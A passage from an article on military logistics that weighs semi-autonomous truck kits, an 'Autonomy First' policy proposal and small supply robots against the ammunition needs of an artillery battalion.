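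Juling considers it unclear whether the drivers saved would justify the cost of thousands of kits. He also reports a view that armies should skip this stage because fully autonomous vehicles will soon make it obsolete. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends an "Autonomy First" policy for the Pentagon, with more funding, commercial software and constant experiments at the front. But armies have expected uncrewed trucks within a few years before, and a unit that waits for them gets no relief for its drivers in the meantime.

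Small robots could instead carry supplies over the last stretch. Soldiers would drive ordinary trucks to the edge of the danger zone and transfer the cargo there, much as the Ukrainian company near Kharkiv takes its robots forward by van. The enemy would have smaller targets, and each loss would cost less. This works for a platoon that needs water and ammunition, but an artillery battalion in heavy fighting uses about 22,500 pounds (10 tonnes) of ammunition a day, according to the thesis. A robot that carries 250 kilograms would need 40 successful trips to deliver that much, and somebody would have to load it each time.
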